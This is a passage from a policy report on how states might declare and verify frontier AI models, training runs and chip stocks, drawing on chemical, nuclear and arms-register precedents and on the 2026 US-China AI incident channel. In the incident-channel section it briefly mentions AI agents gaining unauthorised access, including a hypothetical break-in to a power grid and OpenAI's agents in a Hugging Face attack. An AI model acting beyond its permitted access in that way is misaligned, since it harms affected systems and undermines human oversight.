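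Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors kept finding traces of chemicals that the declaration didn't explain. Syria amended it repeatedly, while its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, several times the number that Syria had declared. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has, presumably because the accusation is politically risky and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. Members of an AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections could easily be just as reluctant to demand them.

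An AI inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the whole product, whereas a chemical inspector can take a sample without harming the factory's business.

The IAEA treats nuclear material much as an auditor treats money. A plant's operator reports to a national authority, the authority reports to the agency, and inspectors compare the books with the material. The main calculation is

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

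A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 88 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for, which measurement errors might explain. The agency counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors try to keep the uncertainty well below that.

A specific declaration can help inspectors expose a state that lies, as North Korea's did. In 1992 the country told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors analysed samples of plutonium and waste and found evidence of several operations and more plutonium. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could disprove the declaration only because they had samples, and exposing the lie didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb.

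This accounting doesn't work for models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the plant a kilogram short. It works better for chips, which an owner can count and which can't be in two places at once. States could therefore balance their accounts for chips and declare models separately, with less confidence in the model declarations.

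Members of the United Nations have reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms since 1993. It covers seven types of weapon, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. Every sale should appear twice, once in the seller's report and once in the buyer's. Differences between the two often have innocent causes, such as different dates or definitions, but anyone can see that they need explaining. More than 120 states took part in a typical year in the early 2000s, but only about 50 did by the late 2010s. Many small countries with nothing to report stopped filing.

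The exporting and importing countries can each report a shipment of chips, but a training run has no buyer or seller to provide a second report. If one country declared exports of 200,000 advanced chips to another that declared only 150,000 imports, officials could ask both about the difference. China stopped reporting to the arms register for nearly a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state. A chip register would face the same dispute from the start, since Taiwan makes almost all the advanced AI chips.

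### What the AI proposals would have states declare

The least demanding option is to adapt the confidence-building measures of the Cold War to AI, particularly military AI. In papers published from 2022, Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examines how states could do this. A government might voluntarily share its strategy and its methods for testing military systems, and name someone for other states to call in a crisis, without having to list models or training runs. States could start quickly, but a rival would learn more about a government's stated practices than about the systems it has built.

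Scholefield and colleagues go much further with their conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Auditors can only examine projects they know about, so each state would in practice have to share with the network what amounts to a frontier registry, listing every developer and training run above the threshold.

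The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at training compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches the lowest threshold after training on about 170 billion tokens, so a state that adopted it would have to declare many unimportant models. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise its threshold. A pause would also have to depend on tests, and the paper quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. Some of the researchers it cites would therefore make developers prove safety, while another wants tests designed to convince policymakers of danger. Declarations would include a safety argument under the first approach and test results under the second.

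Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty, published online with the book, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. States would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before it began, and provide the training code and an estimate of the compute. They would also have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move its chips to sites the agency could monitor.

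The two thresholds fit together fairly well. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second used earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A group too small to declare could therefore pass the reporting threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the banned level. However, the declaration would have to cover university departments and small companies, whereas the conditional treaty could cover only a few large developers. A declaration this broad makes sense only for states that already accept the book's view of the danger. A state that just wanted to know what its rivals were doing would get most of the benefit from a much shorter list.

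### The dispute over unverified declarations

Some supporters of confidence-building measures think states should exchange declarations even if nobody can check them. To fill in a declaration, a government has to find out what is happening in its own laboratories and make someone responsible for knowing. The exchange also helps officials on both sides get to know each other before a crisis. Analysts can compare a written declaration with satellite images, trade figures and later statements, and if it contains a lie, an insider can expose it.

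Sceptics reply that such a system rewards concealment. A dishonest state learns about its rivals' programmes from their honest declarations and gains a reputation for openness while revealing nothing about its own. Its rivals may also trust its declarations when they should be investigating. The Soviet Union, for example, filed its biological reports for years without revealing its weapons programme.

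A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret frontier project. The rival then declares that it has none. An honest state would say this, and so would a cheat, so the analyst should still think 30%. Now suppose that a cheat who makes this statement has a one-in-five chance of contradicting evidence that the analyst already holds. If the analyst finds no contradiction, the chance of a secret project falls to

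(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%.

If the chance of exposure were four in five, it would fall to about 8%. The declaration is informative only to the extent that a state risks exposure by lying, even if the treaty has no inspectors of its own.

Each side is right about part of the form. Unverified figures on large clusters and chip imports would be worth exchanging now, because intelligence agencies or chipmakers' records could expose a false one. Rivals would learn almost nothing from a state's statement that it has no secret algorithm, or that it doesn't use a model for a certain military purpose. The claim about habits is harder to test. Yearly biological reports did create contacts between officials, but the habit has been slow to spread, and nearly half of the members still don't file.

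### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two most important countries for such an exchange, have started discussing AI incidents but not national declarations. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Greek news site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the statements don't specify which incidents count or what information each side would share.

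An incident channel has a narrower purpose than a declaration. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to convince Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

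The United States has only part of such a system, through incident rules in California and, from January, New York. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, which would cover some cases involving AI. Either government's warning could still come late if a company is slow to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face attack.

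Experts also disagree about what should trigger a call. Triolo expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's version would give earlier but many more warnings. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model would count and who would staff each end of the line. The choice of representatives has caused trouble before. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, when the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

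华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for firmer rules, including agreed deadlines, a list of the information to share, and consequences for a side that doesn't report. It argues that without reports nobody can build a record of cases to learn from. It also relays a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could go first. The state could share its methods, but its developers' quarterly summaries are confidential, and the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to any agreement between a state and a foreign power.

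The November meetings seem to have added little in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A further dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網.

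None of these announced commitments requires either country to tell the other about its frontier models, training runs or computing clusters. The closest item on the agenda is testing methods, but a government can explain how it tests models without saying which ones it has. Before the talks began, Triolo expected the two sides to try to define a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A shared definition would be a useful first step, since the two countries can't exchange lists of models until they agree on what belongs in them. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

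### Recognising another country's registry

Countries that trust each other could start with mutual recognition of registrations. If Britain and Canada both had registries, for example, a developer that had registered a model in Britain could sell it in Canada without filing again. The two registrars would need the same definition of a frontier model and a way to request details from each other's files. They would also have to report suspensions to each other immediately, so that a model suspended in one country did not stay on sale in the other.

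Under a similar arrangement between drug regulators, the European Union and the United States have accepted each other's factory inspections for most human medicines since 2019, so one inspection can serve both. Each side first spent years assessing how well the other's inspectors worked. AI registrars would have much less of each other's work to assess, because most have barely started and none has a long record of checking entries.

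Recognition could also encourage developers to register wherever officials ask the fewest questions, much as shipowners sail under the flags of countries with light rules. To prevent this, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whole countries by how well they oversee AI. Members would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate and restrict the sale of chips to them. All developers in a country with a careless registry would then lose customers, so they would have a reason to want a stricter registrar.
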